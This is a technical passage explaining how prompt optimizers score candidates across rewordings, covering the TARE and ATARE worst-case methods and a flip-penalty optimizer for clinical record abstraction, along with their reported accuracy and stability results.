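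$Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $V_{\text{item}}$ reflects differences in difficulty between questions, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ reflects models answering the same question correctly in one version and wrongly in another. The share from $V_{\text{prompt}}$ was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, it was more than half across models.

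Messing also analyzed MMLU and attributed only 2.7% of the variance to the prompt. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the instructions.

Most of the gap probably comes from what the two studies measure. Romanou and colleagues count every answer that changes, while Messing measures uncertainty in average accuracy, where changes in opposite directions cancel. An optimizer chooses by averages, so Messing's figure is closer to the wording effect in the model. Paraphrases were also among the mildest changes Romanou and colleagues made. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered the score by 0.4 points on average over six multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 6.5 for the most harmful change to individual words. GPT-5 was more sensitive, and paraphrase lowered its score by 5.7 points. Because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only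 once, some of the changes they attribute to the prompt may be random variation in the model's answers.

Hua and colleagues also found small effects once a language model judged the answers. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, accuracy on a science benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.1 points across their twelve templates for each of the seven models.

One bad rewrite can greatly inflate the measured effect of wording. Messing's fifth wording for MMLU omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers ran past the length limit before reaching a choice. Messing excluded that wording, but counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

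Wording can also have a large effect on a particular reader even when its average effect is small. In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a benchmark in which language models judge whether answers are safe, the wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, but 12.4% came from wordings that affected some judges differently from others. With only one reader, an optimizer can't distinguish that interaction from a general wording effect. Both can distort its scores, and averaging over rewrites shrinks both.

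How much of a prompt's effect is shared across models depends on what the score measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked twelve models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 responses to each. Prompt effects shared by the models explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and effects that differed by model explained 12%. For the number of ideas, shared effects explained 4% and model-specific effects about 11%. Some of the ten prompts used different strategies, such as asking the model to adopt a creative persona, so these effects combine content with wording.

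None of these studies measured how much an optimizer's candidates differ in content compared with wording. The ratio probably changes during a search. Early candidates may add new information, as the shop's warranty rule did, and then a small wording effect hardly matters. Later candidates are often close variants of one successful prompt, and once they differ little in content, a wording effect of one point can decide which one wins.

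### If the prompt will be used word for word

If the shop runs one prompt on one model and never edits it, a gain from lucky phrasing helps its customers as much as any other gain. Giving up two points to protect against a rewording that will never happen then seems wasteful.

This objection is right for a company if its model stays the same, nobody changes the text, the score measures what the company wants, and the gain isn't just sampling noise. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, with plenty of test questions and a reliable answer key, may meet all these conditions.

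Averaging can be the worse choice even when the prompt might later be reworded or the model replaced. In the noise-free example, assume that the wording effect disappears after either change. The winner chosen on one wording is worth 6.7 points before the change and 2.1 after it, compared with 4.7 and 3.0 for the winner chosen on four wordings. Averaging is therefore better only if more than about two-thirds of the prompt's use comes after the change.

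With enough calls, though, the optimizer can keep much of both benefits. It can choose the candidate by its average score over four wordings, then deploy the wording that scored best. The highest of four standard normal draws is about 1.03 on average, so this last step adds $1.03 \times 3 = 3.1$ points. The deployed prompt gains 7.8 points, of which 3.0 remain after rewording. But to score each wording reliably, the optimizer must test it on the full set of questions, which takes four times as many calls as testing one wording.

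Model changes are the most predictable threat to a wording gain. Liu and colleagues describe re-optimizing every prompt whenever the model is updated as normal practice. A user who does this can use a wording gain until the next update and then look for a new one, but a user who keeps the old prompt may lose the gain or even get worse results than other wordings would give. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores*, the prompts that worked best with Gemma3 tended to work worst with a small ChatGPT model, with a correlation of −0.68 across the 58 prompts. The highest correlation between two different models was 0.52. Successive versions of one model may be more alike than that, but the study didn't test any.

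Edits by other people have a similar effect. A colleague who adds a rule to the prompt may also reword the sentence that produced the gain, with no reason to suspect that its exact phrasing mattered.

A gain that comes only from wording is also useless to a person who reads the winning prompt to learn how to do the task better. People seem to depend less on phrasing than models do. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave language models five equivalent versions of the instructions for judging a text. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the models' verdicts agreed at 0.40 on average across versions, compared with 0.89 when the same version was run again. Ten hired annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

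Some measured gains aren't real, even when the prompt's wording never changes. Hu and Tang ran GEPA with only 16 validation questions and compared its reported gains with results on 600 other questions. On a task that involved sorting bank customers' messages, GEPA reported a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. With 256 validation questions, reported and real gains differed by at most three points on all three tasks. Scoring over rewrites doesn't fix this problem, because the overstatement comes from having too few questions.

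The remaining condition is that the score measures what the user wants, and averaging helps with only some failures of this condition. A phrase that merely suits a rigid scoring program will lose its advantage in most rewrites. But if all the readers judge answers by the same wrong standard, the error will persist across every wording and reader. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compared 16 language models' ratings of elementary-school math lesson transcripts with how much the teachers' students learned. The models agreed with one another more than with expert observers, and combining their ratings often made them a worse guide to learning. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the error. Averaging over wordings and readers can't remove an error they all share, because it counts that error as part of the content's effect.

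## How do optimizers that score a prompt across rewrites work?

An optimizer that tests each candidate in several wordings needs a rule for combining the scores. The calculations above used the mean, but two published optimizers use other rules. TARE ranks prompts by their lowest score across rewrites, and an optimizer for medical records subtracts a penalty for answers that change with the wording.

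### Three scoring rules

Suppose a reader answers 90 of 100 questions correctly with a new prompt, A, but only 70, 72 and 68 with three rewrites of it. With another new prompt, B, it answers 80 correctly, and 79, 78 and 80 with B's rewrites. An ordinary optimizer would compare only the original prompts' scores, 90 and 80, and keep A.

A averages 75 over all four wordings and B averages 79.25, so an optimizer that uses the mean would keep B. An optimizer that uses the lowest score would also keep B, since A's lowest score is 68 and B's is 78.

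The third rule takes the accuracy of the original wording and subtracts a penalty for the flip rate, which is the share of answers that change when the prompt is rewritten. The scores set only a minimum for the flip rate, since a rewrite that scores 20 points lower must have changed at least 20% of the answers. Averaged over the three rewrites, A's flip rate is at least 20% and B's is at least 1%. If accuracy and flips each have a weight of one half, A gets at most (90 − 20)/2 = 35 and B gets at most (80 − 1)/2 = 39.5.

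The rules don't always give the same result. Suppose prompt C scores 90 and its rewrites score 88, 89 and 65. The last row of the table assumes the fewest flips consistent with the scores.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording only | 90 | 80 | 90 | A and C tie |
| Mean of four wordings | 75 | 79.25 | 83 | C |
| Worst of four wordings | 68 | 78 | 65 | B |
| Accuracy with flip penalty | 35 | 39.5 | 40.3 | C |

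The choice between C and B depends on why one rewrite scored 65. If that rewrite means the same as C, a colleague's rewording could cause the same drop, and a cautious user might prefer B. If the rewriter left out a condition, C lost because of the rewriter's mistake. A faulty rewrite makes up a quarter of a mean of four scores, but it can determine a worst-case score by itself, as Messing's incomplete fifth wording for MMLU would have done.

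The worst score is also a noisier measure of content than the mean, because the lowest of four random draws varies more than their average. In the earlier example with 20 candidates, choosing by the lowest score across four wordings would gain about 2.6 points of content, compared with 3.0 when choosing by the mean. But that example assumes that all candidates are equally sensitive to wording. If some are much more sensitive than others, the worst score has an advantage, because the mean can't distinguish a prompt that scores 95 in half its wordings and 65 in the rest from one that always scores 80.

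The flip penalty detects changes that the other two rules miss. One of B's rewrites could lose ten correct answers, gain ten others and still score 80. If B's flip rate were above 10% and A's were at its minimum of 20%, A would win under the penalty rule. A shop that cares only about its overall error rate can ignore such changes, but a hospital probably can't, because a patient's diagnosis shouldn't depend on how the prompt is worded.

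The penalty also counts improvements as flips. A prompt that scores 70, with rewrites that all score 80, gets at most (70 − 10)/2 = 30. A prompt that scores 70 and produces the same answers in every wording gets 35, so it ranks higher, although the first prompt probably has better content and is just poorly phrased. Ranking by the mean would put the first prompt ahead, 77.5 to 70.

Robotics researchers have used averaging and a variance penalty to make reward models less sensitive to wording. These models watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction, and their scores can change when someone rewords the instruction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) averaged each model's scores over five rewordings and, in a separate experiment, trained a model with a penalty on the variance of its scores across paraphrases. Both methods made the scores more consistent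 and more accurate. Neither selects a prompt, because the first averages scores when the model is in use and the second changes the model.

### How TARE looks for a prompt's worst rewrite

Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, built TARE (Textual Sharpness-Aware Evolving) by adapting a method for training neural networks. That method, sharpness-aware minimization, looks for network weights that still work well after small changes. TARE looks for a prompt that still works well after small changes to its text. Its objective is

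$$\min_{p} \; \max_{p' \in B(p,\rho)} L(p')$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which for these tasks is the share of questions that the reader gets wrong. The *neighborhood* $B(p,\rho)$ of prompt $p$ is the set of all texts within a distance $\rho$ of it in meaning. The inner maximum is the highest loss of any rewrite in the neighborhood, and the outer minimum is over prompts, so the solution is the prompt for which this highest loss is lowest.

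*Textual sharpness* is the gap between a prompt's own score and that of its worst rewrite. It is 22 points for A and two for B. The worst-case score is the original score minus this gap, so TARE's rule is also a kind of penalty rule. A prompt with low sharpness can still lose. For example, a prompt that scores 50 in every wording has zero sharpness but would lose to A, whose worst rewrite scores 68.

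No optimizer can test every text in a neighborhood, so TARE tests a small sample. Each step uses a batch of three training questions and starts with the rewriter, which was GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiments, producing three versions of the current prompt. Its instructions are to preserve the core intent, make only minor changes and add nothing false or irrelevant, but also to look for versions that might perform worse. The instructions don't give a value for the distance $\rho$, so the size of the neighborhood depends on what the rewriter treats as a minor change.

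Wan and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt for counting objects. The prompt has four parts: the role of a helpful counting assistant, the task, an instruction to think step by step, and an instruction to provide only the final number. One rewrite changes "helpful" to "supportive" and "count" to "tally". It keeps all four parts, so a large drop in accuracy would suggest that the change in wording caused it.

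The reader then answers the three questions with each rewrite, and TARE picks the rewrite with the most errors. The writing model receives this rewrite, the current prompt, the results for both, and written feedback on the rewrite's answers. Its task is to revise the current prompt so that it avoids the failure, performs at least as well as before, and holds up better under similar changes.

This revision can add content. In another of the paper's examples, "Count the items below" does well until someone rewords it, while "List the items one by one and count them" does well in most wordings. The second prompt also tells the reader how to count, which may make it more stable because the reader has less to work out. That extra instruction might improve the reader's performance under any scoring rule.

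TARE next compares the current prompt $p_t$ with the revised one. The rewriter produces three new rewrites of each, the reader runs all six on the same three questions, and TARE selects the next prompt by

$$p_{t+1} = \arg\min_{p' \in \{p_t,\, \tilde p\}} \; \max_{q \in C(p')} \hat L(q; B_t)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the revised prompt, $C(p')$ the set of three rewrites of $p'$, and $\hat L(q; B_t)$ the loss of rewrite $q$ on the batch $B_t$. The scores of the two prompts themselves don't enter this comparison. Because the current prompt is one of the options, the revision can't win if its worst rewrite does worse than the current prompt's worst rewrite. That guarantee covers only the six sampled rewrites and the three questions in the batch.

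In the last step, TARE runs the worst rewrite of the old prompt and the worst rewrite of the new one on a separate validation set. It accepts the new prompt only if the new prompt's rewrite has a lower loss by at least a set margin, which can be zero. Otherwise, it searches with more rewrites or restricts the rewriter to smaller changes.

The validation check matters because three questions are often too few to show which prompt is better. Suppose B's worst rewrite correctly answers every question that A's does, plus another ten in every hundred. A random batch of three will include none of those extra questions about 73% of the time, and the two prompts will then tie. In a sample step that Wan and colleagues print, the current prompt and its worst rewrite get the same results on all three questions, even though the rewrite drops the instruction to think step by step.

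When all three rewrites tie, the choice of the "worst" is arbitrary, so the validation check does little more than compare a random rewrite of each prompt. This still guards against lucky phrasing, but it is a much weaker test than the worst case in the objective. Performance also dropped only slightly when Wan and colleagues reduced either sample of rewrites from three to one, which leaves no worst rewrite to pick in that sample.

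### Counting TARE's calls

Each step tests three rewrites in the first search and three for each of the two prompts in the selection, which makes 3 + (1 + 1) × 3 = 9 prompt evaluations. Each evaluation covers three questions, and the published runs had 12 steps:

$$9 \times 3 \times 12 = 324 \text{ reader calls}$$

Running only the current prompt on the same batches would take 36 calls. The writing model also needs the current prompt's results, but the formula of Wan and colleagues omits the calls that produce them. Including those 36 calls brings TARE's total to 360.

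Validation probably takes far more calls. Each of the three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, has 100 validation questions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, has 300. If TARE runs each new worst rewrite on the whole validation set, 12 checks add at least 1,200 calls for a BIG-Bench task and 3,600 for GSM8K. An optimizer that tested only the original wording would also need validation calls, so not all of these come from using rewrites.

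TARE also makes about 36 calls to the rewriter and 12 to the writing model, plus the calls that produce the feedback. Each of these may cost much more than a call to the reader, because some of the readers were small models such as Llama 3 8B. Wan and colleagues suggest saving calls by reusing results between the search and the selection, and by keeping a stock of harmful rewrites as starting points for later searches.

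### ATARE and the sensitive parts of a prompt

A small change to an output rule can do more damage than a new role for the assistant. ATARE, an adaptive version of TARE, therefore makes the smallest changes to the parts of a prompt that affect performance most. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in the first version of the paper, described a way to learn which parts these are from the results of the rewrites. The sensitivity of part $j$ is

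$$s_j = \max_{p' \text{ changes } j} \big[\hat L(p') - \hat L(p)\big]_+$$

A part's sensitivity is the largest rise in loss from any rewrite that changes that part, or zero if none does. ATARE combines this with the part's sensitivity in earlier steps and scales the results so that the weights $w_j$ sum to 1. The probability of editing a part is then proportional to $(1/w_j)^\beta$, where $\beta$ is at least 1. If the output rule has a weight of 0.6, the method 0.3 and the assistant's role 0.1, and $\beta$ is 1, the probabilities are 11%, 22% and 67%.

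Learning these weights from a few rewrites is difficult. If one rewrite changes all three parts and the loss rises, the formula attributes the full rise to each part. If all three rewrites change every part, the parts all get the same sensitivity. With only three questions per batch, the loss can rise only in steps of a third.

The 2026 version replaces the learned weights with a fixed order. A language model divides the prompt into three tiers:

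| Tier | What it contains | How much the rewriter may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The core task, format rules and prohibitions | Very little, such as "only" to "just" |
| Method | How to do the task, such as thinking step by step | Moderately, including the order of steps |
| Style | Role, tone and politeness | Freely, including a completely new role |

In the counting example, ATARE can change "helpful assistant" to "cheerful counter", but it leaves the instruction to output only a number almost unchanged. Wan and colleagues justify this order by observing that changes to constraints often make a task fail immediately, while changes to style have little effect. With these tiers, ATARE doesn't have to estimate sensitivities from a few answers, but it can't adapt to a prompt in which the role matters more than the output rule.

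The 2025 version also adjusted the size of the neighborhood, allowing larger changes after several successful validation checks in a row and smaller ones after a failure. The method section of the 2026 version omits this schedule.

Although ATARE searches for the worst rewrite, it changes the most sensitive parts of the prompt least, so a rewrite is less likely to fail because it has broken an instruction. But if a prompt owes its score to a lucky phrase in a format rule, ATARE tests that phrase less heavily than TARE does. Changing the role freely also goes beyond paraphrase, since telling a model to act as a cheerful counter isn't quite the same as telling it to act as a helpful assistant.

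Wan and colleagues also use ATARE to correct wrong solutions to physics, chemistry and biology questions. A model first identifies the main error. The rewriter then keeps the correct steps before the error and writes other versions of the same error. These versions need not be paraphrases, since their intermediate steps and final answers can differ. Feedback on the worst version guides the revision of the original solution.

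### Accuracy and flips in medical records

*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* uses the penalty rule for tasks in which a model extracts information from patients' records. In one task, the model reads a neurologist's notes and chooses one of six labels for the documented type of multiple sclerosis, including "not documented" and "unknown". Hospitals and software vendors often put their own prompts around the same model, so a prompt that works in one wording may soon be reworded.

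The optimizer gives each prompt $P$ the score

$$J(P) = \lambda_{\text{perf}} \cdot F(P) + \lambda_{\text{stab}} \cdot S(P)$$

$F(P)$ is the accuracy of the original wording, and the stability term $S(P)$ is the negative of the flip rate. The main experiment gave each term a weight of 0.5. With a stability weight of zero, the optimizer would score prompts on accuracy alone.

For one record $i$, the flip rate is

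$$\text{flip rate}_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{(k)} \neq \hat y_i^{(0)}\big]$$

where $\hat y_i^{(0)}$ is the reader's answer with the original prompt, $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is its answer with rewrite $k$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The optimizer uses three rewrites. If two of them give the same label as the original and the third gives "not documented", the record's flip rate is one third. The average over all records is the prompt's flip rate. A change from one wrong label to another also counts, although accuracy stays the same.

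The formula compares each rewrite only with the original. If the three rewrites agree with one another but not with the original, the flip rate is 100%, even though half of the six pairs of wordings agree. An earlier framework, ProSA, compares every pair of wordings. In a small check with five prompts, its results correlated strongly with the flip rate.

Each round begins with the current prompt and its three rewrites. The optimizer collects the records mislabeled under the original wording and those whose labels changed most often between wordings. A language model receives examples of both kinds, along with the prompt's accuracy and flip rate, and proposes several new prompts. The optimizer computes $J$ for each and accepts the best one if it beats the current prompt. It stops after a set number of rounds, or earlier if several rounds in a row produce no improvement.

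Unstable records give the writing model information that an accuracy-only optimizer would never pass on. For example, a record may get the right label under the original prompt but the wrong one under two rewrites. This may mean that the original prompt describes the rule for that label too vaguely, and the writing model can clarify the rule before it causes an error under the original prompt.

Equal weights also make one more correct answer count as much as three fewer flips. The experiment used 50 records, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by two percentage points. With three rewrites and 50 records, there are 150 comparisons, so removing three flips lowers the flip rate by the same amount. The optimizer will therefore accept one fewer correct answer to avoid four flips, but not to avoid two.

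A high weight on stability can favor a useless prompt, because a prompt that makes the reader give every record the same label has no flips. On a task with two equally common labels, such a prompt would be 50% accurate and $J$ would be 0.25. A prompt with 80% accuracy and a 30% flip rate would get the same score, so with any increase in the stability weight relative to accuracy, the useless prompt would score higher.

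Some flips may also be unrelated to wording, since a reader can answer differently when the same prompt runs twice. The optimizer could estimate how often this happens by rerunning the original prompt and counting the changed answers. Wan and colleagues reduce this problem in TARE by setting every model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero.

Scoring one prompt takes (1 + 3) × 50 = 200 reader calls, compared with nine in TARE's selection step. A run with four new prompts in each of ten rounds would take 8,200 calls, including 200 for the starting prompt. TARE makes only 324 calls before validation, but each of its scores uses three questions instead of 50. The flip term can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, so a hospital could measure it on records that no doctor has labeled and save the labeled ones for measuring accuracy.

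### Perturbing the reader or the questions instead

The idea of choosing a prompt by its worst result under small changes is older than TARE. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Flatness-Aware Prompt Selection Improves Accuracy and Sample Efficiency*, proposed a very similar objective, but they changed the reader's weights instead of the prompt's wording:

$$\min_{p} \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| < r} L(p, \theta + \epsilon)$$

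Here $\theta$ is the weights and $\epsilon$ is a change to them of size less than $r$. Finding the worst change is difficult, so Shen and colleagues used an approximation. They added random noise to the weights five times, measured how much the reader's predictions shifted, and combined this with an estimate of the prompt's loss. A prompt is called *flat* if the predictions shift little. Flatness alone was a poor guide to accuracy, so their method needs a separate term for performance, as the clinical optimizer does.

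In their experiments, the method chose among 20 handwritten instructions per task for GPT-2 models rather than writing new ones. It also requires access to the reader's weights, which companies don't provide for many of their models, whereas TARE and the clinical optimizer need only the reader's answers. Adding noise to the weights is closer to changing the reader than to changing the wording, although the altered readers are nearly identical to the original.

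Shen and colleagues also analyze a closer precursor, a 2022 metric called Sensitivity, which measures how much a model's predictions change when the prompt's text changes. They show that the difference between this metric and the prompt's ordinary loss equals the average error over the altered prompts, the same kind of average that the mean rule uses.

Several other methods aim for robustness without testing a prompt on rewordings of it. *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PGO (also known as BATprompt), an optimizer that looks for prompts that still work when the task inputs are altered, for example with typos and synonyms. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) optimizes a prompt for the worst-case distribution of test data within a set distance of the original distribution. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) trains the reader itself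 with Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, which disturbs the reader's internal activity to imitate a harmful paraphrase, then adjusts its weights so that it performs well despite the disturbance.

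## How much stability do these optimizers gain, and what does it cost in accuracy?

The published tests of these two optimizers found different effects on accuracy, but they also made different comparisons. On medical records, a penalty for flips made answers more stable but usually less accurate. On reasoning problems, TARE produced more accurate prompts than an ordinary optimizer did. Neither test measured how accurate the final prompts remain after rewording.

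### Nine clinical settings

The experiment in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* covers three tasks, including the task described earlier of labeling multiple sclerosis types. The other two use the dataset from *MedAlign* (Fleming, Lozano and colleagues, 2023), for which clinicians wrote instructions for an AI assistant and the researchers paired them with patients' charts. In the applicability task, the reader decides whether the chart supports the instruction. In the correctness task, it decides whether another model's response to the instruction is correct, with a clinician's verdict as the answer key.

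For each task and reader, the researchers ran the optimizer with accuracy as the only score, then with accuracy and stability weighted equally (joint scoring). They ran each version three times on the same 50 records. The table shows the average final results, in percent.

| Task | Reader | Accuracy, accuracy-only | Accuracy, joint | Flip rate, accuracy-only | Flip rate, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
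| Applicability | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7 | 78.7 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Applicability | Llama-4 Maverick | 63.3 | 52.7 | 30.9 | 3.6 |
| Applicability | GPT-OSS-20B | 65.3 | 64.7 | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| Correctness | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Correctness | Llama-4 Maverick | 60.7 | 57.3 | 22.9 | 16.9 |
| Correctness | GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0 | 53.3 | 45.3 | 26.2 |
| Sclerosis type | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
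| Sclerosis type | Llama-4 Maverick | 76.7 | 68.0 | 22.0 | 19.6 |
| Sclerosis type | GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3 | 88.0 | 17.1 | 15.6 |

Joint scoring lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine settings and accuracy in seven. In an unweighted average across settings, which the study doesn't report, the flip rate fell from 20.8% to 13.4% and accuracy from 71.7% to 68.0%. The flip rate therefore fell by about two percentage points for each point of accuracy lost.

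Two settings, Llama-4 Maverick on applicability and GPT-OSS-20B on correctness, account for 70% of the total reduction in flips. In the other seven settings, flips fell by an average of 2.8 points and accuracy by 2.6. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. For instance, GPT-OSS-20B's two applicability results differ by one correct answer in 150 and three flips in 450.

The choice of reader model mattered more than the scoring rule. With accuracy-only scoring, Haiku averaged 78.0% accuracy and an 8.0% flip rate over the three tasks. Even with joint scoring, Maverick and GPT-OSS-20B were less accurate than Haiku and had higher flip rates, averaging 13.4% and 22.0% respectively.

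### Stable answers that are little better than guesses

Maverick's flip rate on applicability fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, the largest improvement in the experiment. But its accuracy fell to 52.7% on a task with two labels, where random guessing would score about 50%. The reported average and spread imply that the three runs scored 52%, 52% and 54%.

The constant-answer prompt described earlier would produce this pattern. For example, if a prompt requires such strong evidence that the reader almost always answers "no", its accuracy will be close to the share of records whose correct answer is "no".

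Whether this happened depends partly on the balance of the labels, which the study doesn't give. The nearest published figure comes from Fleming and colleagues, whose search program found a relevant chart on its first try for 59% of the general instructions. If the applicability labels had the same balance, always answering "yes" would score 59% and always answering "no" 41%, and neither matches Maverick's result. But the researchers describe their 50 records as a stratified sample, which may mean that they included equal numbers of each label. A constant answer would then score 50%, and a few exceptions could explain the difference from Maverick's score. So Maverick may have given almost the same answer throughout, or it may have consistently applied a clear but mistaken rule. A count of its "yes" and "no" answers would help to distinguish the two.

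The label balance for correctness is easier to estimate. Fleming and colleagues had clinicians judge responses from six models, and the share judged correct ranged from 31.7% to 65%, with an average of about 46%. In a sample with that balance, always answering "incorrect" would score 54%. GPT-OSS-20B scored 53.3% with joint scoring, but it can't have given the same answer every time, because 26% of its answers still changed between wordings. Even so, the two settings with the largest gains in stability both ended with accuracy close to guessing.

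### Choosing and judging prompts on the same records

The optimizer appears to have chosen prompts on the same 50 records used for the final results. The study calls these records held-out, but the optimizer scores every candidate on them and shows the writing model examples of its mistakes. The study describes no separate test set for the chosen prompts.

This probably exaggerates both the stability gain and the accuracy cost. Accuracy-only runs favor prompts that happen to do well on these records, so their accuracy would probably fall more on new records than that of joint runs. Joint runs also favor prompts that happen to have few flips on these records and with these rewards, so their flip rates would probably rise on new records.

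Not all of the lost accuracy was traded for stability. On sclerosis types, joint scoring lowered Maverick's accuracy by 8.7 points and its flip rate by only 2.4. With equal weights, the joint score ranks prompts by accuracy minus flip rate, which was 54.7 points after the accuracy-only runs and 48.4 after the joint runs. The accuracy-only runs therefore found prompts that rank higher even on the joint score. The same happened with Haiku on applicability and sclerosis types, by less than a point each time. The joint runs may have had worse luck in the search.

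The flip rate also doesn't show how accurate the rewrites are, because a flip can correct a wrong answer as well as spoil a right one. For tasks with two labels, a rough estimate is possible if right and wrong answers are equally likely to flip. With accuracy $a$ and flip rate $f$, the average accuracy of the rewrites is then

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)f$$

For Maverick on applicability, this gives 55.1% after accuracy-only scoring and 52.5% after joint scoring, so the unstable accuracy-only prompts would still be slightly better after rewording. Across all six two-label settings, accuracy-only prompts score 66.3% in their original wording, compared with 62.0% for jointly scored prompts. The estimates for the rewrites are 60.3% and 59.5%, so rewording removes most of the accuracy-only lead but not all of it.

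The assumption that right and wrong answers flip equally could be wrong in either direction. Accuracy-only scoring favors prompts whose exact wording happens to produce right answers, so rewording may make right answers wrong more often than it corrects wrong ones. But reader models may be less certain of their wrong answers, which would make those answers more likely to flip. A hospital might still accept lower accuracy in exchange for consistent records, but the experiment doesn't show that joint scoring makes reworded prompts more accurate.

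### Are accurate prompts also stable?

Accurate prompts aren't always stable, so an optimizer needs a separate term for stability. The clinical researchers compared accuracy with flip rate for Llama 3 70B on the applicability task, using several equivalent prompts and three rewrites of each. Prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates, and some of the most accurate prompts were unstable.

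The reader model's confidence was only a weak guide to stability. For MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, the stability of an answer had a correlation of 0.20 with the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, and chance could plausibly explain that correlation.

A much larger study, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the finding about accuracy. One model wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, another responded to all 132,000 prompts, and a third scored the responses from 1 to 100. When instructions had higher average scores, their scores varied much less between wordings. This variation statistically accounted for 70% of the differences in average score.

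But those 12,000 instructions cover different tasks, including code, mathematics and stories. An easy task can get a high score in almost any wording, and scores that average close to 100 have little room to vary. The clinical comparison kept the task and the reader the same and changed only the prompt, as an optimizer does. Xie and colleagues' variants also included typos, vague conditions and irrelevant background, so the variation reflects more than paraphrasing.

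In their follow-up experiment, which is more relevant to prompt writing, a model added technical terms and explicit directions to prompts in six subject areas, with 2,000 samples in each. Scores varied less between wordings in all six areas, but the average score did not always improve. It rose in four areas, with code going from 77.2 to 83.2, and fell in creative writing (from 78.9 to 72.6) and health (from 83.5 to 81.5).

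### TARE's gains over an ordinary optimizer

Wan and colleagues compared TARE and ATARE with TextGrad, an optimizer that revises a prompt using written feedback on the reader's answers but doesn't test paraphrases of the prompt. All three used the same number of steps and the same small batches. The helper model was GPT-4o in one set of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another.

The table shows TARE's gains over TextGrad on separate test questions, in percentage points. Each cell gives the result with GPT-4o, then with Claude. The last two columns average all eight comparisons for each reader.

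| Reader | Counting objects | Time sequences | Shuffled objects | GSM8K | TARE average | ATARE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.2, 7.1 | 6.5, 1.3 | 5.7, 2.0 | 2.1, 2.6 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 1.4, 5.9 | 1.8, 1.3 | 5.6, 4.0 | 0.5, 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.3, 1.0 | 0.3, 1.5 | 0.0, 0.0 | 2.2, 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4, 1.1 | 1.7, 0.7 | 3.7, 10.0 | 1.3, 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
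| Llama 3 8B | 2.9, 7.5 | 1.0, 2.5 | 2.0, 7.8 | 0.0, 0.0 | 3.0 | 6.2 |

TARE's gains ranged from 0 to 10 points and averaged 2.6, while ATARE's ranged from 0 to 14 and averaged 3.6. The largest gain was for Llama 3 8B on the shuffled-objects task, which requires tracking five objects through a series of swaps. With Claude as the helper, Llama's accuracy was 64.5% with TextGrad's prompt and 78.5% with ATARE's.

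Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the five readers, gained the least. On shuffled objects it scored 99% with every method, including a plain request to think step by step, so there was almost nothing to improve. Llama 3 8B scored 81.8% on GSM8K with every method, which suggests that no optimizer found a better prompt than the plain request.

The individual gains are imprecise, and Wan and colleagues give no error bars. The three reasoning tasks have 100 test questions each, so an accuracy of about 90% has a standard error of three points. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, the standard error is about one point, and the average gains were only 1.1 points for TARE and 1.0 for ATARE. Still, neither optimizer did worse than TextGrad in any of the 40 comparisons, which would be unlikely if chance were the only cause.

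### Do the rewrites cause TARE's gains?

TARE makes roughly 360 reader calls before validation, ten times as many as it would need to run only the current prompt. With that many calls, TextGrad could have tested each prompt on 30 questions per step instead of three. Wan and colleagues didn't compare the two methods with equal numbers of calls, so extra testing may explain part of TARE's advantage.

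With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, removing any one of these parts of TARE and ATARE lowered accuracy: the search for harmful rewrites, the revision method that uses those rewrites, or the validation check. Each part therefore seems to help. But removing the search also removes its calls and feedback, so the result doesn't show that testing rewrites is better than using the same number of calls on more questions.

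In another test, accuracy generally rose as either sample grew from one rewrite to three, then stayed about the same up to eight. Three rewrites therefore seem to be enough for most of the accuracy gain. They may not be enough to find a rewrite that seriously damages the prompt, which this test didn't measure. As noted earlier, the drop with only one rewrite was slight, so choosing the worst of several contributed little.

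The quality of the rewriter also mattered little. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced GPT-4o as the rewriter, accuracy fell by less than 5% on every task. Using the weaker model to revise the prompts instead lowered accuracy more on the shuffled objects task.

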